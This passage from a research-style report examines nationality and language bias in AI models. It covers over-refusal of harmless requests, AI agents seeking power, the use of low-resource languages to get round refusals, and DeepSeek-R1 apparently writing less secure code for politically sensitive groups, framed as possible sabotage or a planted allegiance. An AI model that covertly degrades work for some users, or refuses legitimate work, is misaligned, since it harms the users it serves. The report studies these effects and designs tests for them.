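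If a model had a 20% chance of refusing a control request from an American, an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise the chance to about 26% for a Chinese user. The average difference over all requests is smaller, because a model will answer or refuse many requests whatever the user's country.

Users from countries close to China fared about as badly as Chinese users, while those from neutral countries and US allies fared about as well as Americans. A Jordanian would therefore probably fare about as well as an American, and a Russian or an Iranian somewhat worse. But these are averages over 21 countries, and each country appeared in only nine or ten requests of each type per combination, too few to give a reliable figure for any single country. The countries close to China are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than US allies, so the models may be reacting to one of these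 traits rather than to the alliance.

The control is most relevant to a water utility, since repairing a pump doesn't take power away from anyone. An engineer who has lost the password to a pump controller and asks how to get back in resembles the users who wanted to get around a barrier on their own devices. If she were Chinese, a model might refuse her slightly more often than it would an American colleague. A model should rarely refuse a routine request, such as changing the pump's restart delay, so her nationality could make little difference there.

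Refusals also became more common when the prompt named countries. Averaged over all combinations of countries, the refusal rate was 24.7% in the control, compared with 20.3% when no countries were named. For the disempowerment requests, it was 23.1% compared with 14.5%. The researchers stated the user's country in a block of text added to the system prompt, so the countries themselves may not be the only cause. If they are, an operator that names its country in its instructions could get more refusals even if it is American.

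### The developer's country

The researchers found no link between a model's country of origin and the side it favoured, though they had expected American models to favour the American side and Chinese models the Chinese side. Both groups refused disempowerment requests less often when the target was on the American side. The odds of refusal were 22% lower for the American models and 13% lower for the Chinese ones, and the gap between these figures could easily be due to chance. With only 12 models in each group, however, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

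The developer's country can still influence what a model says about politics. Martorell and colleagues cite Buyl and others (2026), who found that models tend to reflect their creators' ideology and that Chinese models judge the People's Republic more favourably. A model could praise its developer's government and still refuse Chinese users more often. Martorell and colleagues also cite Haslett and others (2025), who found that Chinese models answer surveys on moral values more like Americans than like Chinese people. This may be because Chinese and American developers train their models on much of the same text.

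### Requests from AI agents

In another version of the test, the user claimed to be an AI agent. For example, the graduate who wanted to run the archive became a newly deployed research agent that wanted the same job. The models refused every type of request more often in this version. Refusals of power grabs rose from 21.8% to 29.7%, and refusals of control requests rose from 20.3% to 23.3%. When the target of a power grab was a single person, the refusal rate nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.3%.

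The models had some reason to be more careful, because the agent always sought power for itself. Usually, an agent asks another model for help with its user's work. The agent in Amman, for example, would not be seeking power if it asked a second model to check the pump script, so the three-point increase in the control is the better guide to such requests. The researchers did not test an AI agent and a user's country together, so it is unknown whether the two effects would add up.

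The agents in this test also existed only as a claim in the text. They used no tools and stopped after the first answer, whereas a real agent can often work around a refusal.

The other PowerBench results have similar limits. Each model answered each version of a request once, which is enough for averages over hundreds of requests but gives little evidence of how one model treats one country. The researchers also switched off reasoning, the text that a model can write to work through a problem before it answers. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning reduced refusals on average, but its effect on the differences between countries is unknown. The judge recorded only whether an answer gave significant help, so a vague plan for a Chinese user and a detailed one for an American would both count as answers.

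### When the question names a nationality

In August 2026, Google's AI search tool gave very different advice to people who typed that they were alone with someone, depending on that person's nationality. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), a Euronews article, reports that the tool suggested making tea for a Briton and mentioned an Italian's charm. For an Algerian, it asked whether the user felt in danger and gave emergency numbers, and for a Somali it could recommend calling the police. But it told someone who was alone with a Haitian that nationality made no difference.

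Google agreed that the results were not what they should be and promised improvements. It also said that the answers depended on the exact search and that the problem was not specific to one group. By 26 August, the same searches produced general advice or a request for more context. The report's dates conflict, since it puts Google's reply on 20 August and the start of the users' tests on 23 August.

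The French website Next repeated the test with the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones and described Roma people as dangerous. Next's comparison is somewhat stronger evidence than the search results, because it covered a range of nationalities and found the same tendency in products from three companies. Users had chosen and shared the most striking search results, so those results do not show how often such answers occurred.

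These searches gave the nationality of the other person in the room, not the user's. An Algerian who typed the sentence about an Italian might have got the same friendly advice as a French user. The answers were insulting to Algerians and could have led someone to call the police for no reason, but they do not show that Google's search works less well for Algerian users. They were not refusals either, since everyone who typed the sentence got advice.

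Most research on selective refusal likewise varies a country unrelated to the user. Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) studied harmful requests aimed at people of 21 nationalities. According to Martorell and colleagues, each of three American models refused least often when the targets were Americans. American targets also had the least protection in PowerBench. This result disadvantages Americans, because the models are more willing to help someone harm them. Researchers who counted only refusals might report the same result as favouritism towards Americans.

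Kim and others (2026) asked models for jokes that mock a group of people, varying both the user and the target. The models refused more often when an American wanted to mock Chinese people than when a Chinese user wanted to mock Americans. They may have followed a social norm that mocking a more powerful group does less harm. That norm would also fit the PowerBench results on taking power from the United States, but it would not explain why the models refused Chinese users more often in the control.

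A country can also be part of a role the model plays. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four models to adopt the identity of a person from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation, such as after a quarrel with their parents. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, ranged from 3.3% for Latin American and Caribbean countries to 6.0% for the Asia-Pacific region. The other three models hardly ever refused.

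When Llama was told to play a person of a given nationality, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine accounted for a disproportionate number of its refusals. As a North Korean, it sometimes would not even say how it felt to get into a crowded bus or to see its father come home after a long illness. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model over-cautious about certain countries. A model that refuses to play a North Korean may still answer a North Korean user. But an operator could run into these refusals by telling an agent to write as a Saudi engineer, even if all its users were Swedish.

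Refusals may also depend on which country a question is about. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, wanted to distinguish political censorship from refusals that prevent harm. They took questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as those about Tibetan independence, and had a model write comparable ones about China, the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. They also turned tweets censored in five countries into explicit prompts.

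They then replaced each of the resulting 3,600 prompts with a milder one, asking only whether the model could answer questions about the topics involved. Yadav and colleagues counted a refusal of this milder question as censorship, and concluded that most of their seven models practised some form of it. This criterion is debatable, since a cautious model might also decline to discuss a topic like terrorism in general terms. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. The researchers did not tell the models who was asking, so the result would apply to a French student of Chinese history as much as to a student in Beijing.

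Of these studies, PowerBench has the most direct evidence on the effect of the user's own country, because it states that country in the system prompt and estimates its effect separately. Stating the country outright may, however, have a larger effect than subtler cues.

### The language of the request

PowerBench also translated its requests into Spanish, German, French, Portuguese, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. For every type of request, the refusal rates averaged over the models were within five percentage points of each other across these languages and English.

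Refusal rates varied much more between languages for individual models than for the average across models. The averages were similar only because the models differed in which languages they refused most often. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13.9% of the power-related requests in English and 26.4% in Swahili, while ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo refused least often in Swahili, at 9.2%, and most often in Chinese, at 22.9%. Grok 4.3 refused 35.1% in English but only 19.3% in Chinese. For 20 of the 22 models compared, the gap between languages was larger than chance would explain.

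These refusals do not seem to result from a shortage of training text, though such a shortage may explain why models make more mistakes in Hausa or Zulu. The researchers found no relation between how much web text exists in a language and how often models refuse requests in it. For example, the models refused more often in Hindi than in languages with more text and in languages with less. The order of languages by refusal rate was similar in the control for most models, so the effect was not limited to requests about power. A utility in Kenya that chose a model by its refusal rate in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the model would refuse Swahili-speaking staff.

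*HealMed* (2026) found that refusals of medical questions were rare in all nine languages it tested. The study put open-ended questions to four commercial models and collected 400 answers per language from each. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44% overall. It refused no questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only two questions across all nine languages, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

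Answer quality can still differ between languages when refusal rates are this low. *HealMed* also had a language model rate the answers of ten models from one to five. On average, 10% of the answers in English scored below three, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Many of the African-language answers used wrong medical terms or switched to another language. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It scored slightly higher in the languages for which less text exists, so it combined a low refusal rate with good answers. The study gives no refusal rates for the open-weight models, which lost the most quality, but an answer in broken Zulu could leave a patient worse informed than a clear refusal would.

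### Fewer refusals and weaker protection

A low refusal rate is good for harmless requests and bad for dangerous ones, and some requests fall in between. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 short sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini refused none in either language.

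The researchers regard the 169 refusals as mistakes because the sentences were neutral and did not try to provoke anything harmful. Of these refusals, 104 were for sentences about race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this appears to be the term's share of all refusals, since 30 of 169 is 17.8%. Each term appeared in 50 sentences, so GPT-5.2 would have refused 30 of the 50 about a Black person, or 60%. None of these terms caused a refusal in Swahili, which suggests that the model was reacting to the English words more than to their meaning.

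GPT-5.2 answered all of the harmless requests from Swahili speakers, which is better service if refusing such requests is a failure. But declining to finish a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" is not obviously wrong, because finishing it could easily lead to a stereotype. Stereotypes appeared in 51% of GPT-5.2's Swahili responses about race, compared with 39% of its English ones.

The refusals may account for much of this difference. The paper's statistics imply about 600 sentences on race in each language. If none of the 104 refusals counted as a stereotype, about 47% of the English sentences that GPT-5.2 completed contained one. In that case, the model was almost as prone to stereotypes in English as in Swahili when it answered, but it refused more often in English. The Swahili prompts were machine-translated and contained mistakes, which may also have affected the results.

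Refusal is the right response to clearly harmful requests. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 such requests, each in English and Somali, about weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, self-harm and similar subjects. Another model classified the responses as refusals, harmful help or unclear text. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked a sample and labelled the few responses that the judging model declined to classify.

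| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in English | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

All four models refused much less often in Somali than in English, but they mostly replaced the refusals with unclear text, such as repetitions, unrelated remarks or answers in another language. Only Llama and Gemma gave harmful help more often in Somali, while Aya gave it less often. Dahir found that only nine of the 30 harmful answers to Somali prompts were coherent and mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma.

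The gap depends on how a study counts unclear text. PowerBench treats an answer that does not engage with the request as a refusal. Under that rule, Aya would have counted as refusing 96% of the harmful requests in Somali and 83% in English, which would have reversed the gap. In PowerBench itself, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning appeared to refuse 86% of the Swahili requests and 8% of the English ones, but its Swahili was unusable, and the researchers excluded it and another model from the language comparison.

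Unclear text prevents some harm, but it does not protect people as well as a refusal does. Someone who asks in English how to injure themselves may get a warning or a suggestion to seek help, while someone who asks in Somali may get a few meaningless sentences. The protection is also accidental, because a model that wrote better Somali but had not learned to refuse in it would give more usable answers to harmful requests. Gemma wrote the best Somali of the four models and produced all the coherent harmful answers, although it also refused most often.

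Larger models have had this weakness too. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2023, Yong and others got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests nearly 80% of the time by translating them into languages with little training text. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the SomaliBench result covers four small models, so neither result establishes how well current frontier models refuse harmful requests in Somali. PowerBench covers recent models and includes Swahili, but its requests involve no harmful methods.

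Besides protecting Somali speakers less, the models usually failed to help them with harmless requests. Dahir gave the models 50 such requests in Somali. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other three models at most 2% each. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests, although it had refused only 5% of the harmful ones.

Weaker safeguards in one language also affect people who don't speak it. An attacker who knows only English can use a program to translate a request into Somali and the answer back into English. That attacker could target a pumping station in Ohio as easily as one in Amman.

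A developer that trained a model to refuse harmful Somali requests more often would also have to include harmless Somali requests in the training. Otherwise, the model might learn to refuse anything that looks like Somali, and the technician would get even less help than before.

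## Insecure code when a prompt names a politically sensitive place or group

In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions named a place or group politically sensitive in China. The best-known figure comes from one of 121 versions of the prompt and is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Outsiders who tried to repeat the result found no difference, but their tests were too small to refute it. Nearly all the evidence comes from single requests for code, so it does not show what happens when an agent writes, runs and corrects a program over many steps.

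Insecure code is a form of degradation that users can easily miss, because a program with a security hole may do everything they asked for. If an agent wrote a web page for a pumping station in Amman and left out the password check, the page would show the engineers the correct pressures, but anyone else could see them too.

### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. The researchers ran the model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek may have added to its app or API, so whatever they found must come from the trained parameters.

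The researchers compiled 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added context irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers combined 12 options for the type of organisation with nine for the place or group, including "none" in each set, to make 108 versions. Another 13 versions named a specific organisation, for a total of 121. The researchers sent each task with each version five times, so every model received 30,250 prompts.

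Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee also scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check this judge. Against those scores, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that were flagged. CrowdStrike does not report which scores counted as vulnerable, or whether the judge could see the place or group. If the judge was stricter with code that mentioned Tibet, that could account for part of the difference.

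Attacking the code is a more objective way to test its security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a test of how surrounding code affects security, builds each program, checks that it works and then runs a known exploit against it. The exploit is the same regardless of who requested the program, but a failed exploit does not rule out other weaknesses.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes two further rates, which The Washington Post had published in September 2025.

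| Context given to DeepSeek-R1 | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike calls the rise from 19% to 27.2% an increase of almost 50%. It is a 43% increase, or about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred.

The post compares R1 with two unnamed open-weight models from Western companies, a 70-billion-parameter non-reasoning model and a newer 120-billion-parameter reasoning model. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a baseline of 16% for one of the Western models, so R1 was competitive when the prompt contained no context. The post gives no rate for either Western model with the Tibet prompt, so readers cannot check how much of the increase was specific to DeepSeek.

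In a PHP task involving PayPal, R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt gave no context. When the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, though its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a later test, R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur group, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The researchers repeated this request and found severe flaws every time, whereas a football fan club's website had milder ones. The two website prompts differed in more than the group they named, so this comparison is less reliable than the main experiment.

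The prompts described the organisation that would use the code, not the programmer's nationality, so an American writing software for a clinic in Lhasa might have triggered the effect too.

### How strong the Tibet result is

Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 prompts per setting, and 27.2% of those is exactly 68. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the added words had no effect. Here it depends on how precisely the researchers knew the 19% baseline.

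If the model's exact rate were 19%, 250 prompts would produce 47.5 vulnerable programs on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies by chance, would be about 6.2 (the square root of 250 × 0.19 × 0.81). The 68 cases are 20.5 above the average, or 3.3 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

However, chance also affects the baseline rate. If the baseline comes from the one setting without any context, it rests on 250 prompts too, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two rates is about 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 8.2 points is 2.2 times that standard deviation, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from one point to 16. The lower p-value would be about right if the researchers had averaged the baseline over all 25 settings that added no place or group, but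 they describe it as having no trigger words, which fits the single setting better.

The experiment also had 120 settings to compare with the baseline. Even if none of the added words had any effect, about 3.6 of those comparisons would be expected to reach a p-value of 0.03 by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. This lowers the limit to about 0.0004, which the Tibet result does not meet under either assumption about the baseline.

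This correction is strict, and would be too strict if the researchers had predicted the Tibet result. The description of CrowdStrike's *Prompted to Fail* (2025), a podcast episode about the project, suggests that they started with a more general question about the risks of programming with R1. But they clearly had politics in mind when they chose the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the South China Sea, so treating all 121 settings as random guesses would also be unfair.

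These calculations treat the 250 answers as independent, but five runs of the same task tend to give similar results. The roughly 20 extra vulnerable programs could all come from four tasks that R1 solved securely in all five runs without the context and in none with it. That would be weak evidence about other tasks, since four tasks would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The evidence would be much stronger if the extra cases were spread over 20 tasks. Because both settings used the same 50 tasks, the researchers could compare them task by task, as *A.S.E 2.0* does, but the post contains no results for individual tasks.

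The choice of baseline matters even more, because the Tibet prompt added both an industrial control system and a place. According to the Washington Post's figures, the control system alone apparently raised the rate to 22.8%, or 57 of 250. Adding Tibet then accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The published experiment therefore gives little evidence that the word "Tibet" made this request more likely to produce insecure code.

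The Islamic State result is stronger, but it depends on another assumption. No whole number of cases out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the researchers probably excluded refusals. R1 refused 61% of the requests for the Islamic State. If it refused control-system requests at the same rate, about 95 answers would remain, 40 of them vulnerable. Compared with the 57 of 250 for control systems alone, this gives a p-value of about 0.0004, roughly equal to the corrected significance threshold. But R1 may have refused easier or harder tasks more often, which would make the remaining tasks not comparable.

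Uren, who writes a security newsletter, suspects that CrowdStrike selected particularly egregious results. He notes that the 27% rate comes from one very specific scenario and assumes that the rates were lower for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. CrowdStrike's write-up and the Post's report together give rates for only four of the 121 settings. CrowdStrike says that several additions to the prompt, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the rates or name the statistical test.

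The researchers could answer much of this criticism by comparing data they already have. Twelve of the settings, with 3,000 prompts in total, include "based in Tibet", and 12 matching settings name no place. If the average rates were, say, 22% and 19%, the p-value would be about 0.004 before allowing for repeated runs. That would be statistically significant even after a correction for all eight places and groups.

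CrowdStrike cautions that the trigger words make R1 write insecure code more often on average, not every time, and that it lacks the information to determine the cause. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products and advertises them below the post. DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

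### Refusals after a finished plan

R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always wrote it. A rate this high is hard to attribute to chance or to a judge's mistakes, so it is better evidence of political influence than the Tibet figure.

The researchers could read R1's reasoning. In some cases, R1 wrote there that Falun Gong was sensitive and that helping might be against policies, but that it would focus on the technical question. It then wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with system requirements and pieces of code, but replied only that it could not assist with the request.

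CrowdStrike calls this refusal an "intrinsic kill switch". The refusal came from the model's parameters, since no outside filter was running, but this doesn't establish the separate mechanism that the name suggests. Training may have taught the model to refuse in its final answers but not while reasoning.

An agent could behave differently at this point because many agents save files and run commands between stretches of reasoning. A late refusal might leave a half-changed control script behind, though the researchers didn't test this.

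### Attempts to repeat the result

An independent attempt to reproduce the insecure code found no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four tests, which he carried out with a colleague in a research training programme:

- They gave R1 20 tasks, each five times, with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and had a language model score the code from 1 to 5.
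- They changed the judge's question to a simple yes or no about a specific weakness.
- They tested whether R1 could still solve ordinary programming problems when the prompt contained a trigger.
- They used 282 samples per setting from CyberSecEval 4, a dataset by Meta and CrowdStrike, and checked the code with a program that searches for known insecure patterns.

The third test included a fictional company that supplies control systems to municipal waterworks and promotes Falun Gong. R1 solved the problems normally and began to refuse only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

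These results weaken the original claim only a little. With 100 answers per setting, as in the first test, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant at the usual threshold less than a third of the time, compared with about two thirds of the time with 282. R1's code was also vulnerable in 85% of cases without any trigger, so it had little room to get worse. A commenter suspected that the judge was too strict, but agreed that the code was insecure after reading the answers. gersonkroiz cautions that neither of them has a background in security and that the original post omits details they would have needed.

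The gap between 19% and 85% shows how much such a rate depends on the tasks and the scoring. It may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Two teams that report testing R1 may therefore have tested versions that behave differently.

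For newer Chinese models, the main evidence comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which works mostly for the US government. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. These prompts placed the user in a foreign government, whereas the R1 result involved groups that China's government opposes. The finding also contrasts with Tom's Hardware's account of the CrowdStrike experiment, in which R1 wrote its safest code for American projects.

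Booz Allen prompted the models in English and Mandarin to write, check and modify code, and scored each sample by several methods. It also repeated the scenarios with Russia to check that the effect was specific to China. It ran key tests up to 15 times, which is enough only if the results are combined across many scenarios. If the true rate for a single scenario were 20%, the rate measured in 15 runs would have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points.

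American models show less sign of such an effect, although researchers have tested them with different cues. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B that they were assisting a developer of a particular nationality, gender and level of experience. They compared more than 35,000 programs, written with one of 18 such descriptions or with none, and found no systematic pattern in the security flaws. The share of problems Gemini solved was on average 1.54 percentage points lower with a description than without one, while GPT-OSS solved more problems with every description.

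This is the more relevant study for the Indian engineer in Amman because it varies the nationality of the person asking. But its tasks were algorithmic puzzles, which offer fewer opportunities for security mistakes than a login page, and its nationalities were not chosen for being politically sensitive. There appears to be no published test of whether American models write less secure code for groups that are controversial in the United States. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant differences between models on topics sensitive in the US, but it examined answers to questions, not code.

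### Three explanations

Some commentators treat the insecure code as deliberate. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presents the figures as evidence of how far DeepSeek is "designed to suppress" sensitive inputs, and FDD (2025), an American think tank, links the result to the threat of cyber espionage. A model that its developer had trained to harm particular groups in this way would have a planted allegiance, which is a hidden tendency to favour a person, company or state. Flawed code would be less obvious than a refusal and could let an attacker in later.

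However, this pattern would be odd for sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw, and R1 openly refused almost half the requests for Falun Gong. Those refusals would warn the target. A user could also avoid the effect by not mentioning the group. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

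CrowdStrike instead suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Training a model to follow these rules might teach it negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which might then affect its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In the best-known experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect in R1 would run in the opposite direction, from politics to code, so the experiment makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

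There is better evidence that later training makes Chinese models treat these topics differently. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Topics sensitive in China stood out more than any other group, whereas in the American model Llama 2 they fell below the average for harmless topics. The study didn't examine code, and its comparison cannot show whether a change was intended.

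The third explanation is that a model may have learned to associate some groups with violence, crime or failure, as with the stereotypes about dialect speakers, and that this may affect the code it writes for them. This explanation does not depend on Chinese politics. The Islamic State's 42.1% fits it well, because texts from almost every country condemn the group. Wording unrelated to politics can also affect code quality. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), models solved fewer programming problems when the prompt pressured them than when it was neutral. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a prompt could change how often open-weight models wrote insecure code.

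The Washington Post raised a related possibility, that the training data contains worse code from regions such as Tibet than from the United States. This might explain an effect of place names, but it is unlikely to explain one for the Islamic State, which publishes little software that a model could learn from. Some Slashdot readers suspected that any irrelevant detail would distract the model. But then "based in the USA" should also have made the code worse, and American projects reportedly got the safest code.

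### Tests that could separate the explanations

A new experiment could compare groups that differ in how widely they are condemned and how sensitive they are in China. The Islamic State is widely condemned, Tibetan organisations are sensitive mainly in China, and a Norwegian choir, for example, would be neither. Chinese and American models would receive the same prompts. If a general association is responsible for the insecure code, naming the Islamic State should worsen the code of all the models, and naming Tibetan organisations should have little effect on the American ones. If political training is responsible, naming Tibetan organisations should worsen mainly the Chinese models' code. The published R1 figures are consistent with both causes operating together.

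Researchers could test the effect of R1's political training more directly by giving the same coding tasks to the original model and a copy altered to remove its censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes such copies, which independent groups made by training R1 on uncensored answers or by removing the parameters most associated with censorship. If the additional flaws for Tibet disappeared in the altered copy while those for the Islamic State remained, the political training would be the likely cause of the Tibet flaws. The alteration might also change the model's general coding ability, so the comparison would need to include prompts that name no politically sensitive place or group.

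Researchers may also be able to change the suspected cause inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature (a pattern in the model's internal calculations) linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3. The researchers measured how these features affected answers to 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Someone could suppress the feature in R1 while the model writes the control software for Tibet. If the code became safer, the feature would be part of the cause.

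None of these tests would reveal what DeepSeek intended, because a deliberate effect and an accidental one could use the same feature. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from people who worked on the model. Training examples that paired Tibetan customers with insecure programs would point to sabotage, whereas a set that contained only approved answers about Tibetan history would make a side effect more likely. The finished model's behaviour can still provide a clue, because a side effect should also make R1 worse at other work for the same groups, such as translating a manual, while sabotage could be limited to exploitable code.

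## How to test whether nationality makes a difference

The recalculation of CrowdStrike's Tibet figure showed that a result can depend heavily on the baseline, the number of comparisons and the number of separate tasks. Testers can settle all three before they collect data. The basic method is a paired test, in which testers give an AI system the same task twice and change only the nationality cue. Researchers have mostly used such tests on chat models with single questions. Testing an agent requires the same statistics, but more preparation and more detailed records.

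### Building the test

Suppose an association of water utilities wants to know whether an agent that schedules maintenance works equally well for all its members. The association first writes tasks whose results a program can check. Each task is a folder with pump logs, a list of spare parts, the service intervals for each pump and the dates each technician is available. The agent has to produce a schedule for the next three months. The program marks the schedule as a failure if it omits a pump due for service, sends a technician to two places at once, or takes a pump and its backup out of service at the same time. The association writes down this definition of failure before the first run so that it can't later choose one that produces the result it wants.

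The testers then prepare two versions of each folder for every cue:

| Cue | Where the agent finds it | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | User profile | Indian engineer | Canadian engineer |
| Location | System prompt | Plant in Jordan | Plant in Ohio |
| Language | Comments in the control script | Arabic | English |
| Ownership | Contracts folder | Chinese company owns 40% | Dutch company owns 40% |
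| Named country | Pump logs | Camp for Syrian refugees | Camp for Ukrainian refugees |

The testers change only one cue at a time. If they changed the profile, language and location together, they would not know which had caused a gap. But testing cues separately could miss an effect that appears only when they combine, like Claude's extra refusals for people who were both foreign and poorly educated in the MIT experiment. A second round can combine the cues that look most suspicious.

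Location is hard to vary on its own because it can change the correct answer, for example when the two places have different weekends. The testers can avoid this by listing each technician's available dates in the folder, so that the same schedule is correct in both places.

Language is even harder to test, because a translation may be less clear than the original. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that machine translation into Cantonese kept introducing Mandarin and needed extensive correction. Their Farsi prompts were formal, although many people write to chatbots informally. A native speaker who knows pumps should therefore check that the Arabic comments contain the same information as the English ones and read like something an engineer would write.

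A test also needs several names, companies and wordings for each country. In the MIT experiment, the disadvantage for highly educated Iranians disappeared with a different set of biographies. A test with only one Indian engineer could likewise produce a result that depends on that engineer's profile.

The testers run the two versions of a task close together, in random order, on the same version of the model. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the folder and an empty memory. If they ran all the Jordanian versions on Monday and all the Ohio versions on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday could look like an effect of location. Even without an update, a model's scores can vary between servers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found differences of up to about three percentage points for one model.

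Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce random variation, unless the lower setting is the one under study. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false question, a model that would be wrong 10% of the time for one country and 40% for another would then be right every time for both, hiding the gap. If the error rates were 45% and 55%, the model would always be right for the first country and always wrong for the second, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

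### Three controls

An agent's results vary even between identical runs, so the testers also run some versions twice without changing anything. Kaplan did this with 40 versions and settings of two small open-weight models. On questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points. If a study compared two countries once on a test of that size, a three-point gap would be no larger than the typical difference between identical runs.

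The second control swaps two countries between which the testers have no reason to expect a difference, such as Uruguay and Fiji. They draw a new pair for each task and decide at random which country is "first", so that any real preference for one country cancels out. Martorell and colleagues included such a swap in PowerBench and found no bias beyond chance. If the swap shows a clear gap between first and second countries, the test is probably faulty. For example, the program may always run the first country's version before the second's.

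The testers also need to check that their test would detect a real difference. For some tasks, they can give one version to a weaker model, or tell the agent not to check its work, and see whether the results show a difference. Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice for this purpose. Its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 12 points lower than that of the same model trained on correct advice, so his test could detect a change of that size.

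### Measuring the difference

Suppose the association runs 1,000 different tasks, once with each version of the location cue, and gets these results:

| | Succeeds for country B | Fails for country B |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds for country A** | 908 | 12 |
| **Fails for country A** | 30 | 50 |

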